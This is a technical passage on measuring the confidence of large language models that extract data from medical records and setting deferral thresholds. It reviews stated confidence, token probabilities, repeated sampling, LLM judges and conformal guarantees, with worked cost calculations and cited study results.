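A user who cannot see token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The user can request a value and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply, show the model its own answer and ask how likely it is to be right, or ask for three guesses with a probability for each. This uses a few extra tokens and works with any model.

The confidence score a language model states is just more generated text, and nothing ties it to the model's actual error rate. It also tends to be high. *Performance of the Large Language Models* tested four models on 237 questions from the Chinese nurse licensing exam. GPT-4o gave a confidence of 8 or higher to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones, so a threshold of 8 would have deferred only four of the 71 errors. Almost all the scores were so close to the top of the scale that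 no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old and were answering exam questions, so these figures may not carry over to extraction.

### A test on coronary CT reports

In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence on a real extraction task. They also asked whether either could reveal errors in the report itself.

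The reports described coronary CT angiography, a scan that shows how far disease has narrowed the heart's arteries. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model running on the institution's own computers, read the findings for one vessel at a time. It put each segment of the vessel into one of six categories, from 0% to 100% narrowed, and the vessel took the worst category among its segments. In the same reply, the model rated its own confidence and the report's ambiguity, each from 0 to 1. The researchers also computed scores from token probabilities. The main one was the margin between the top two tokens at the least certain position in the category.

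Outside radiologists labelled the same reports. The model disagreed with them on 110 of 1,077 vessels from 253 patients, an error rate of 10.2%, and was only one category off in 103 of the 110. Some of the disagreements may not be real errors, because one radiologist labelled each report without a second check and the prompt had its own conventions, such as taking the lower end of a range like "mild to moderate".

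The researchers adjusted for the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium in the arteries and which vessel was narrowed. After this adjustment, the odds of an error were 4.15 times as high for each standard deviation of extra uncertainty, as measured by the margin (95% confidence interval 2.57 to 6.69). The odds ratio was 1.62 for stated confidence and 1.44 for stated ambiguity.

The table shows how well each measure separated errors from correct values. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a worse score than a randomly chosen correct value, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

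| Measure | AUC alone | AUC with the clinical facts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts only | 0.805 | – |
| Token margin | 0.580 | 0.862 |
| Token perplexity | 0.784 | 0.819 |
| Stated confidence | 0.727 | 0.825 |
| Stated ambiguity | 0.729 | 0.825 |

The margin was the worst of the four measures alone but the best when combined with the clinical facts, where it raised the AUC by almost 0.06, compared with about 0.02 for each stated measure. Perhaps the typical margin differs between severity categories, so a narrow margin is a warning in some categories and normal in others. A hospital could combine the measures in the same way, but it would first need a large set of labelled vessels.

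The clinical facts alone did better than any uncertainty measure alone. One reason is that some categories are much harder than others. The model matched the radiologist on 97% of vessels labelled 0% narrowed but on only 70% of those labelled 25–49%.

The model's stated confidence and ambiguity ratings ranked the vessels almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, even though the prompt explained the difference between the two and instructed the model to rate them independently.

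The researchers also split the vessels at the median margin. The uncertain half contained 69 of the 110 errors, compared with about 55 expected in a random half. If a hospital deferred that whole half, the error rate among accepted vessels would fall only from 10.2% to 7.6%. Without the clinical facts, the margin would be far less useful for deferral than one might expect from its odds ratio of 4.15.

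To test whether uncertainty could reveal a wrong report, the researchers compared the CT results with invasive angiography, the reference standard for serious blockages, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries through a catheter. They had angiography results from within 90 days of the CT scan for 1,641 vessels in 729 patients. In 476 vessels (29.0%), the two tests disagreed about whether there was a serious blockage. Adding the margin to the clinical facts raised the AUC for predicting these disagreements from 0.618 to 0.625, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

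The researchers had both a radiologist's label and an angiogram for 138 vessels. Angiography contradicted the CT value in 42 of them, and the model had correctly extracted the CT value from the report in 38 of those 42. CT often overestimates narrowing, especially where calcium blurs the image, and a clearly written overestimate is still easy to read. Uncertainty about reading a report therefore does not measure whether the report is right. A hospital can use this uncertainty to find reports the model misread, but needs other evidence about the patient to find reports that are wrong. The sample comes from one institution and is too small to rule out a weak link between the model's uncertainty and errors in the reports.

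A report that expresses doubt is a partial exception, because the doubt is in the text. Stated ambiguity was still associated with disagreement between the two tests after correction for multiple comparisons, although it raised the AUC by only 0.012. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), confidence thresholds worked for findings that the radiologist had called definitely present or absent, but no threshold brought hedged findings up to the target accuracy. The system therefore sent every report containing a hedged finding to a person, and it still accepted 140 of 255 reports.

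### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times. Language models usually pick tokens with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, so a doubtful answer may change from run to run. If 18 of 20 runs return "adenocarcinoma", the confidence score is 0.90. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods suit closed models because they need only the model's output. However, 20 runs take about 20 times as much computation as one.

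*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence scores that need no token probabilities. Four models each answered 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times. One score was the model's stated confidence in the first run, and another was the share of runs that gave the most common answer. A combined score multiplied an answer's share of runs by its average stated confidence. If 12 of 20 runs chose an answer with an average confidence of 80%, that answer scored 48. The table gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

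| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Share of runs agreeing | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Stated confidence was almost useless for Gemini 3 Pro but was the best score for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so a hospital can't assume a signal that works for one model will work for another. The study had only 94 cases, so many of the smaller differences could be chance, and it tested diagnosis from images, which is a different task from reading records. Fewer than 20 runs may be enough, because the models were about as consistent over five.

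Running a model several times does not reveal a mistake it makes every time. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 medical questions in which a familiar phrase points to the wrong answer, and ran each model 15 times. The best model was right 52% of the time, and the agreement between runs made all the leading models look more reliable than they were. The questions were deliberate traps and the models were from 2024, but medical records can contain similar traps, such as a preliminary diagnosis that a later paragraph overturns.

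One remedy is to combine agreement with checks that do not depend on the model. Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, extract 52 measurements from heart MRI reports and give each a score that averages three parts:

- **Agreement:** how close the values from three runs are to each other.
- **Plausibility:** how close the value is to the average in published reference data. This part is lenient, as a value three standard deviations from the average still scores 0.88, so it mainly catches gross errors such as a misplaced decimal point.
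- **Consistency:** whether the value fits the others in the report, according to 22 formulas. If the heart pumps out 70 ml of the 140 ml in a full ventricle, the ejection fraction must be 50%.

Of 100 sampled values that scored below 0.7, 42 were wrong, compared with one of 100 that scored above it. Because the second figure is based on a single error, the true rate could be quite different. Unlike a score based only on reading difficulty, the formulas can also expose a mistake in the report itself. But they work only for numbers that are related to each other, and most fields in a pathology report are not.

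### Different prompts and different models

Developers can also vary the question instead of repeating it. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (2022) proposed comparing the outputs of several prompts to learn when GPT-3 was uncertain. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) measured how much the answers change, using three prompts that asked for the same fields in different words. Murin ran each prompt on GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, over the same 1,500 hospital discharge summaries. The temperature was zero, so differences did not come from deliberate random sampling.

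For one field, the main reason for admission, the models chose from 47 options. Rewording the prompt changed GPT-5.4's answer in about one note in eight. The two models disagreed on almost half the notes, so a hospital that deferred every disagreement would send that many to a person. When one model is much weaker than the other, disagreement may reflect the weaker model's limitations more than the difficulty of the note.

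Another 17 fields recorded whether the note documented something, such as a fall risk, with the options "yes", "no" and "not documented". Of the disagreements between prompts on these fields, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". If every disagreement were deferred, reviewers would therefore mostly be deciding whether a note denied something or never mentioned it. Users who don't need that distinction can merge the two options first and avoid most of these deferrals.

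Murin measured only agreement, so the study cannot show how often the disputed answers were wrong. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-linked and uncertainty-based staged framework for phenotype validation using large language models*, compared their results with physicians' labels. Their system used brain imaging reports from 24 Korean hospitals to decide whether patients had been admitted for a stroke. It averaged the confidence values from an ensemble and used their entropy to measure uncertainty. Among 1,072 test cases, F1 was 0.94 for the 507 with low uncertainty and 0.57 for the other 565.

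The system then retried the uncertain cases with a prompt that included similar cases from the confident group. It accepted another 280 and left 285, or 27%, for manual review. F1 for the 280 was 0.82, so the retry reduced the reviewers' work but let through more errors per case than the first round.

### Signals inside the network

Users of open models can also read the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. One simple method is to feed the numbers from the last layer into a small classifier. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* includes this approach in a comparison of methods for predicting diagnoses.

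In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) use a language model's activations to find unsupported statements in discharge summaries. They run a finished summary through the model twice, once with the hospital record and once without. If the record raises the probability of a drug's name from 0.01 to 0.90, the record probably supports that name. If the probability hardly changes, the name may be plausible filler. They train a classifier on these changes and hundreds of other internal signals, using summaries in which medical experts have marked the unsupported passages.

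With one type of classifier, the AUC was between 0.88 and 0.94, while the entropy of the token probabilities alone scored between 0.43 and 0.54. Unsupported words made up only 7.3% of one dataset and 2.1% of the other, and when they are that rare, a classifier can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure, ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The researchers tested summaries, not coded fields. Two passes take far less computation than 20 repeats, but a hospital would need an open model and a set of records that experts have marked by hand.

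### Checking each value against the record

In a second pass, the same language model or a different one checks whether the record supports each extracted value. Developers often call this model a judge. Kim, Foty and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data*, add a judge to an extraction system and use a statistical method to limit the share of wrong values that it accepts. This requires at least one more model call per record. If the first model misreads a badly scanned page, a judge that reads the same page will tend to confirm the error.

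The best evidence on what judges miss comes from clinical notes rather than coded fields. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on notes from medical consultations, with the transcript as the source. The researchers work at Composo, a company that runs such judges. They made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and checked whether the judge scored the flawed note lower. With ties counted as half, guessing would give 50%. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, and in 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact.

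In practice, a judge sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, the best of the scored designs flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of perfect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking eight times, rewording the prompt and having software optimize it did not make the judges usable at the computing budget tested. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because a missing fact leaves no text to point at.

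Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A multi-step version found 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the perfect notes. A single prompt with the same steps found more, but still only 36.9%, and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the perfect notes.

### Findings that the model never extracted

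Most confidence scores apply to a value the system extracted, so they don't cover values it missed. If a report describes three metastases and the model lists two, each of the two may score 0.99. The third has no score, so no threshold can flag it for review.

A form with fixed fields reduces the problem. "Does this report state a grade?" is the kind of specific question that helped the judges, and the system can score the answer "not stated" like any other. Fields that hold lists, such as metastases or drugs, still have the problem because nobody knows in advance how many entries there should be.

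Even with fixed fields, the scoring rule can hide omissions. In Yu and colleagues' heart MRI system, 15 of the 40 errors on test reports were values in the report that the model left out. The system's agreement score treats two empty answers as a perfect match, so agreement is 1 if all three runs miss a measurement. If the other two parts of the confidence score then take their default value of 0.7, the average is 0.8, and the system accepts the omission.

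Studies can miss omissions in the same way. In the coronary CT study, radiologists labelled reports from 270 patients, covering five vessels per patient and 1,350 in total. The model returned no value for 260 vessels, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Many of these gaps are probably legitimate, since one of the five vessels, the ramus intermedius, is absent in many people. But 17 patients had no value for any vessel, which anatomy can't explain. The excluded vessels are not counted among the 110 errors, so they don't affect the 10.2% error rate or the AUC of any score.

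## Setting the threshold

A confidence score ranks cases, but someone still has to decide how low a score to accept. A registry or hospital can base that decision on how much harm errors do and how much work reviews take, on the accuracy it needs, or on how many cases its staff can review. The best ranking is the same for all of these, and only the cut-off differs. Hengartner, Cuellar and colleagues (2018), in *CAT*, prove that for any given deferral rate, accepting the answers most likely to be right lets through the fewest errors.

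### The cost of errors and reviews

Chow's 1970 rule needs one number, c, which is the penalty for declining to answer as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The software should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. If the penalty for a review is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the cut-off is 0.90.

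This version of the rule ignores the reviewer's own mistakes. To include them, let p be the chance that the software is right, e the cost of an error, r the cost of a review and h the reviewer's error rate. Accepting the software's value costs (1 − p) × e on average. Deferring costs r for the review plus h × e for the errors the reviewer makes. The software should therefore accept when (1 − p) × e is no more than r + h × e, which rearranges to:

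p ≥ 1 − h − r/e

If the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time and an error costs as much as ten reviews, the cut-off is 1 − 0.03 − 0.10, or 0.87. It is lower than Chow's 0.90 because a fallible reviewer removes less of the risk. The cut-off never rises above 0.97, however costly errors are, because above that the software is more reliable than the reviewer.

The table applies the rule to the earlier invented example of 1,000 histology reports. For each threshold, it gives the total burden, counted in reviews, for a registrar with a 3% error rate.

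| Threshold | Software errors accepted | Reports reviewed | Registrar's errors | Total cost if an error costs 10 reviews | Total cost if an error costs 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 80 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 0.70 | 44 | 80 | 2.4 | 544 | 4,720 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 200 | 6 | **460** | 2,800 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 400 | 12 | 580 | **2,200** |
| Review everything | 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 1,300 | 4,000 |

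When one error counts as much as ten reviews, the rule's accuracy cut-off is 0.87. The rule accepts reports scoring 0.90 to 0.95, which are 93% correct, and defers those scoring 0.70 to 0.90, which are 80% correct. A threshold of 0.90 therefore gives the lowest weighted total of errors and reviews in the table. When one error counts as much as 100 reviews, the cut-off rises to 0.96 and the 93% group also goes to the registrar. Reviewing everything leaves 30 errors, compared with 18 at a threshold of 0.95, because the software gets 99% of the top 600 reports right and the registrar is less accurate on them.

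Chow also worked out how quickly the benefit of deferral shrinks. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) reports the result that the slope at any point on the curve of errors against deferrals equals the chance of error at which the system starts to defer. With a cut-off of 0.87, the next report to be deferred has a 13% chance of being wrong, so deferring 100 more like it removes about 13 software errors. With a cut-off of 0.97, deferring another 100 removes about three, and a registrar with a 3% error rate would introduce about as many.

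The rule depends on accurate values of h and p. The value of h should be the reviewer's error rate on deferred cases, which may be harder than average. If a registrar gets 15% of those wrong, the cut-off falls from 0.87 to 0.75. The value of p should be a true probability, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice.

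This second problem is less serious than it sounds, because the exact value of p matters only near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.80, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A registry can therefore group checked reports by score, as in the example, and look for the score at which observed accuracy drops to 87%, which may not be 0.87.

### When one kind of error costs more

Some errors are much worse than others. Suppose that software checks pathology reports for metastasis, and that a missed metastasis is 100 times as bad as having to review a report, while a false alarm is only ten times as bad. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) extends the cost of deferral to this situation by weighting each of the reviewer's errors according to its type.

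Let q be the probability of metastasis. Accepting the answer "no metastasis" has an expected loss of 100q. If the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time in both directions, deferring has an expected loss of 1 + 0.03 × (100q + 10 × (1 − q)). The two are equal when q is about 0.013, so the software should defer unless "no metastasis" is almost 99% likely to be correct. The same calculation gives a much lower cut-off for the answer "metastasis".

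| Software's answer | Cut-off if either error costs 10 reviews | Cut-off if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No metastasis | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Metastasis | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The cut-off for "metastasis" falls below 0.90, its value with a perfect reviewer, because a real reviewer might wrongly change a true positive to a negative, which is the more serious mistake. If a registry doubts that its registrars would miss 3% of metastases that software had already flagged, it should use a smaller h for those cases, which will move the cut-off back up.

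Separate thresholds also help when the scores are less reliable for some answers than for others. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are very inaccurate and proposed a different threshold for each class.

### Aiming for a target accuracy

Many organisations cannot quantify the consequences of an error. For this reason, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the user set an acceptable error rate instead. A registry can use its own registrars' accuracy as its target, as Peluso and colleagues did when they set theirs at 97%.

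The registry runs the software on labelled reports held out from training and sorts them from highest score to lowest. It then goes down the list, counting how many answers are right. The threshold is the lowest score at which accuracy so far still meets the target.

Hengartner and colleagues plotted this curve for 22,571 pathology reports from Louisiana. Their software chose among 139 tumour sites, and when it answered every time, it was wrong on 24.64% of reports. Manual coding reportedly had an error rate below 5%. The software reached 95% accuracy when it answered only for the highest-scoring half of the reports, and 99% when it answered only for about the top fifth. The method has not changed, but these shares are out of date because later networks code about 92% of sites correctly without deferring any reports.

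They also had the software defer whenever it chose a site with few examples in the data. With this rule, the software could accept about 30% of reports at better than 99% accuracy. When they kept only sites with more than 1,000 examples, accuracy rose above 99.5%. The rule helps because the software makes more errors on rare sites, but a registrar must then code every one of those cancers by hand. Even without such a rule, a high threshold can have the same effect on any code that never gets a high probability.

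A threshold that meets a target for average accuracy can still accept some unreliable answers. In the histology example, a threshold of 0.70 accepts 920 reports, of which 876 are correct, so it meets a 95% target. But only 80% of the 120 accepted reports closest to the threshold are correct, and the higher accuracy of the others keeps the average above the target. The cost rule would have deferred those 120 because it is based on each group's chance of error. A registry that uses a target should therefore also check accuracy just above the threshold.

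### Working within the reviewers' capacity

Sometimes the threshold depends on how many cases the reviewers can handle. Singh and colleagues treat deferred cases as a queue, so the number deferred each day has to stay below the number the reviewers can finish. If 1,000 reports arrive each day and three registrars can each review 80, the system must defer less than 24% of them. At 30%, the backlog would grow by 60 reports a day.

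The registry can then set the threshold from the scores alone, without labels. It finds the score below which 24% of recent reports fall, or slightly fewer to leave room for busy days. But this method doesn't measure accuracy. Singh and colleagues suggest relaxing the error target whenever reviews exceed the budget, which limits the queue but allows more errors when staff are short.

The threshold that meets the accuracy target may defer more reports than the staff can review. In 2018 the SEER registries covered about 30% of US cancer cases. Hengartner and colleagues estimated that the same staff could cover the whole country if the software deferred no more than 30% of reports, leaving aside the cost of building the infrastructure. Their own software needed to defer 50% to match manual accuracy. To cover the whole country, the registries would have had to accept more errors, hire more people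 or find better software.

The metastasis study that deferred 27.1% of reports set its threshold at the point where deferring more would bring little further benefit. Registrars had labelled 60,471 reports from 29,632 patients at four SEER registries. The researchers divided the reports into five parts, keeping each patient's reports together, and tested the network on each part after training it on the others. They tried thresholds from 0.5 to 1.0 and plotted recall for metastatic reports against the share deferred. Recall climbed steeply at first and then levelled off. An algorithm that finds the sharpest bend in a curve put the threshold at 0.955. At that threshold, average recall was 0.969, and precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) rose from 0.864 to 0.951.

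The bend in the curve is a reasonable threshold when nobody knows how to weigh staff time against missed cases, but its position depends only on the curve's shape. It would be in the same place if the registries had half as many staff or if a missed metastasis mattered ten times as much. The US has no federal requirement to collect this information, so each deferred report could add to registrars' existing workload.

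The single threshold also led the network to defer 48% of the reports that registrars had labelled positive, but only 18% of those labelled negative. Recall counts only accepted reports, so the high figure excludes almost half of the metastatic ones. The network deferred 57.8% of all reports for ovarian and fallopian tube cancers, so a registry with many such patients would need more reviewers than expected from the average deferral rate.

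A registry that has chosen a threshold to meet a target or fit its review capacity can use the cost rule to work out how many reviews that threshold treats as equivalent to one error. If reviewers are wrong 3% of the time, deferring every answer with less than a 95% chance of being right implies that r/e is 0.02, so one error is equivalent to 50 reviews. At two minutes a review, that is 100 minutes of a registrar's time. If nobody would spend that long to prevent one wrong histology code, the threshold is too strict.

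### Why a threshold can pass its test and still fail

All these methods except a pure capacity limit depend on a sample of checked cases, and the sample may have a lower error rate than future records. Suppose a registry wants at most 3% of accepted values to be wrong, but the true error rate above some threshold is 4%. If the registry checks 100 accepted values, it will find three or fewer errors about 43% of the time and wrongly approve the threshold.

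Searching for the lowest threshold that passes increases the danger, because the registry is comparing many thresholds on the same reports and is more likely to choose one for which the sample happened to contain few errors. A threshold that only just meets the target on the sample therefore probably passed partly by luck.

The usual correction is to compare the target with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate. The bound is the highest true error rate that could still plausibly have produced so few errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a recipe for deferral:

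1. At each threshold, count the accepted cases in the sample and the errors among them.
2. Find the highest error rate at which that many errors or fewer would still occur at least 5% of the time. This is the upper bound at 95% confidence.
3. Start from the strictest threshold and move down, stopping before the bound first exceeds the target.

If the true error rate is 3%, the chance of getting n correct answers in a row is 0.97^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 99. A registry therefore needs 99 accepted cases with no errors to show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 3%. If it finds one error, it needs 157 cases in total.

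In the histology example, the threshold of 0.90 let through 20 errors in 800 accepted reports. That 2.5% error rate is within a 3% limit, but its upper bound is about 3.6%. At 0.95, with six errors in 600 accepted reports, the upper bound is about 2%. The registry could adopt the stricter threshold and do up to twice as many reviews. It could also check more reports before deciding, which takes work once, whereas an overly strict threshold adds reviews every day. If it found the same 2.5% error rate in 8,000 accepted reports, the upper bound would be about 2.8% and the 0.90 threshold would meet the limit.

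Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance of approving a bad one by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how testing them in a fixed order avoids this. If the registry decides the order in advance and stops at the first failure, it can approve a bad threshold only if it approves the earliest bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

However, the registry should choose the starting threshold for the scan in advance, and it should be one that is likely to accept several hundred cases. With a 3% limit, a threshold that accepts fewer than 99 cases fails even if every answer is right, so a scan that started at the highest threshold would end immediately.

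An earlier method by Geifman and El-Yaniv finds a threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and divides the permitted chance of failure among the steps. They tested it on a standard set of small photographs with an error limit of 2% and a confidence of 99.9%. The software accepted about 85% of the test pictures and got 1.5% of those it accepted wrong. It could have accepted more and stayed within the limit, but requiring such high confidence made the threshold stricter.

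Each extra threshold needs its own evidence. If a registry sets thresholds for five fields at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one misses its target could be as high as 25%. Using 99% confidence for each lowers that chance to at most 5%, but raises the minimum number of error-free cases per field from 99 to 152. Setting a separate 3% limit for each of 600 histology codes would take at least 59,400 accepted cases even at 95% confidence, and many codes are too rare to supply 99 cases each.

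### What conformal methods promise

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use checked cases to turn any score into a statement with a known error rate. In its basic form, the software returns a set of possible codes instead of one. It uses the checked cases to find a probability cutoff that the correct code usually meets, then includes every code that meets it, so that the set contains the correct code in, say, 95% of new cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how to use these sets for deferral, by sending a case to a person if its set has more than a chosen number of codes.

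The 95% applies to all cases, not just accepted ones, which a user could easily miss. Suppose 500 of 1,000 cases produce a set with a single code, and the software accepts those. The sets may omit the correct code in 50 of the 1,000 cases. If all 50 are among the accepted cases, only 450 of the 500 accepted values, or 90%, are right.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea from sets to other measures of loss. The method adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the sample and picks the least strict setting at which the average loss meets the limit. For example, if a registry checks 999 reports and wants accepted errors to be at most 3% of all reports, it can allow 29 errors in the sample, because the imaginary case brings the total to 30 in 1,000.

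This margin is much smaller than that of a confidence bound because the guarantee is weaker. The loss stays within the limit only on average across the samples the registry might have drawn. The registry draws only one sample, and the threshold set from it may lead to a loss above the limit. A confidence bound limits the chance of that happening.

Conformal risk control also requires two assumptions. The first is that the checked and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled together without changing the probabilities. This assumption fails if a new hospital starts to send different reports. The second is that the loss on each case never rises as the setting gets stricter.

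Selective error, the measure that most users care about, violates the second assumption. If the registry accepts ten reports and only the highest-scoring one is wrong, the error rate is 10%. If it then raises the threshold and accepts only the top five, the error rate rises to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that for losses that can rise in this way, the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

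The share of all reports that are both accepted and wrong does satisfy the assumption, since deferring another report cannot add an accepted error. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes this measure from the average error per accepted case. The two differ widely when the software accepts only a small share of reports. If it accepts 100 of 1,000 reports and gets 20 wrong, accepted errors are 2% of all reports but 20% of accepted ones. The first figure suits a registry with a fixed limit on errors across its whole database, while a clinic that relies on each accepted value needs the second.

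Bai and Jin offer a method for each measure. Each method uses the checked cases to score every new case, with higher scores for stronger evidence that the answer is safe to accept, and accepts the cases that score high enough. Both guarantees hold for samples of any size, but they still hold only on average and require exchangeable cases.

Recent work also suggests that simply choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target on checked cases often comes close to meeting it on new ones. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that this rule misses its target by at most an amount that depends on how much the threshold moves when one case is added or removed. With 1,000 checked photographs and a 90% accuracy target, the estimated shortfall was at most 0.6 percentage points, and actual accuracy was just under 90%. Raising the target by the estimated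 shortfall brought accuracy slightly above 90%. The method from *Learn then Test* also met the target but accepted fewer photographs.

The shortfall is small when the scores rank cases well and the sample is large. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) similarly concludes that non-monotone losses can be controlled if there are enough checked cases for the number of thresholds tried.

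### A guarantee tested on drug labels and X-ray reports

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, applied conformal ideas to values that large language models extracted. They set a limit on the share of accepted extractions that are wrong, and described the result as a guarantee. Their confidence score was the geometric mean of an extraction's token probabilities. They chose the threshold on a random half of the extractions, the calibration set, and tested it on the other half.

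The first set of documents was 1,000 drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, which follow a standard layout. GPT-4.1 extracted drug names, conditions and side effects, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, checked each extraction against the label. Of the 110,664 extractions with both a confidence score and a check, 97.7% were fully supported. GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections, so its answers were right more often than its scores implied. But it was overconfident on the section on use in children, where only 74.3% of its extractions were correct.

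With one threshold for all sections and an error limit of 5%, the system accepted every extraction, because the overall error rate was already 2.3%. With a separate threshold for each section, it still accepted every extraction about side effects, but deferred 41.5% of those about contraindications, 59.8% about drug interactions and all of those about use in children. The single threshold had passed the children's section only because the much larger and easier sections kept the overall error rate low.

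The second dataset was 100 chest X-ray reports in which physicians had marked body parts and findings. Shrestha and Kim counted an extraction as correct only if it matched the physicians' exact words and category. GPT-4.1 and another model, Llama-4-Maverick, were both overconfident on these reports. No threshold met an error limit of 5%, so the system deferred every extraction. The table shows the results with a limit of 10%.

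| Extracted items | GPT-4.1: correct before deferral | GPT-4.1: deferred | Llama-4-Maverick: correct before deferral | Llama-4-Maverick: deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items, one threshold | 79.8% | 59.3% | 86.5% | 19.6% |
| Body part | 83.4% | 57.3% | 86.5% | 41.4% |
| Finding definitely present | 82.7% | 52.1% | 90.5% | 0.2% |
| Finding definitely absent | 83.3% | 62.6% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
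| Uncertain finding | 30.5% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |

The last four rows use a separate threshold for each category. Neither model's error rate on uncertain findings fell below the limit at any threshold, so the system deferred all of them. *RadAnnotate* also found no threshold that worked for hedged findings.

Judging by the table, much of the gap between 59.3% and 19.6% probably comes simply from the models' different starting error rates. Before deferring anything, Llama-4-Maverick got 13.5% of its extractions wrong and GPT-4.1 got 20.2% wrong, against a limit of 10%. On definite findings, Llama-4-Maverick was already within the limit. Shrestha and Kim call the two models similar in quality and attribute the gap mainly to Llama-4-Maverick's better calibration.

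The scores would have been a poor guide to setting the threshold. For body parts, both models needed a cut-off above 0.999, so a hospital that chose 0.99 because it seemed strict would have accepted too many errors. On most sections of the drug labels, the same cut-off would have deferred correct answers unnecessarily.

The guarantee did not hold in the test. With a 10% error limit, at least 90% of accepted extractions should be correct, but in the X-ray reports 87.6% were correct for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama-4-Maverick. On the drug labels, 94.8% of accepted extractions about drug interactions were correct, just below the 95% target.

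This is partly because Shrestha and Kim set the threshold at the lowest score that kept the error rate in the calibration half within the limit, with no margin for chance. For the guarantee, they cite *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), but that method requires an upper confidence bound and a loss that never rises as the setting gets stricter. Their procedure has no such bound, and its loss, the share of accepted extractions that are wrong, can rise as the threshold gets stricter.

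One test below target doesn't disprove a promise about averages, since another random split might have come out above it. But for this threshold rule, the promise is proven only up to the kind of shortfall that Angelopoulos describes. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the calibration half contained about 600 accepted X-ray extractions for GPT-4.1 and 1,050 for Llama-4-Maverick. With samples of that size, a 95% confidence bound would have required an observed error rate of about 8% instead of 10%. That would have deferred more extractions and probably closed much of the gap to the target.

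Even a proper bound would have been too optimistic for new reports, because Shrestha and Kim divided the data by extraction, so extractions from the same X-ray report could be in both halves. If a report is hard to read, several of its extractions may be wrong, and 1,050 extractions from 100 reports then contain less information than 1,050 from separate reports. To learn how a threshold will work on next month's reports, a hospital should keep all extractions from the same report, and preferably the same patient, in one half.

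## Which records are deferred, and why

A threshold determines how many records go to a person, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with them. The most detailed evidence on the causes comes from the abstaining classifier for US cancer registries, whose developers studied which words led it to abstain.

### Deferral by field

In their 2020 study of reports from Louisiana and Kentucky, Dhaubhadel and colleagues tested the classifier on a fifth of the reports, kept out of training. The classifier coded six fields at once and could abstain on each one separately. The table gives the test results. Its last column is an estimate, from the published figures, of how many of the deferred reports an ordinary network would have coded wrongly.

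| Field | Possible codes | Accuracy without deferral | Reports deferred | Accuracy on accepted reports | Deferred reports an ordinary network would get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 4 | 97.9% | 0% | 97.9% | – |
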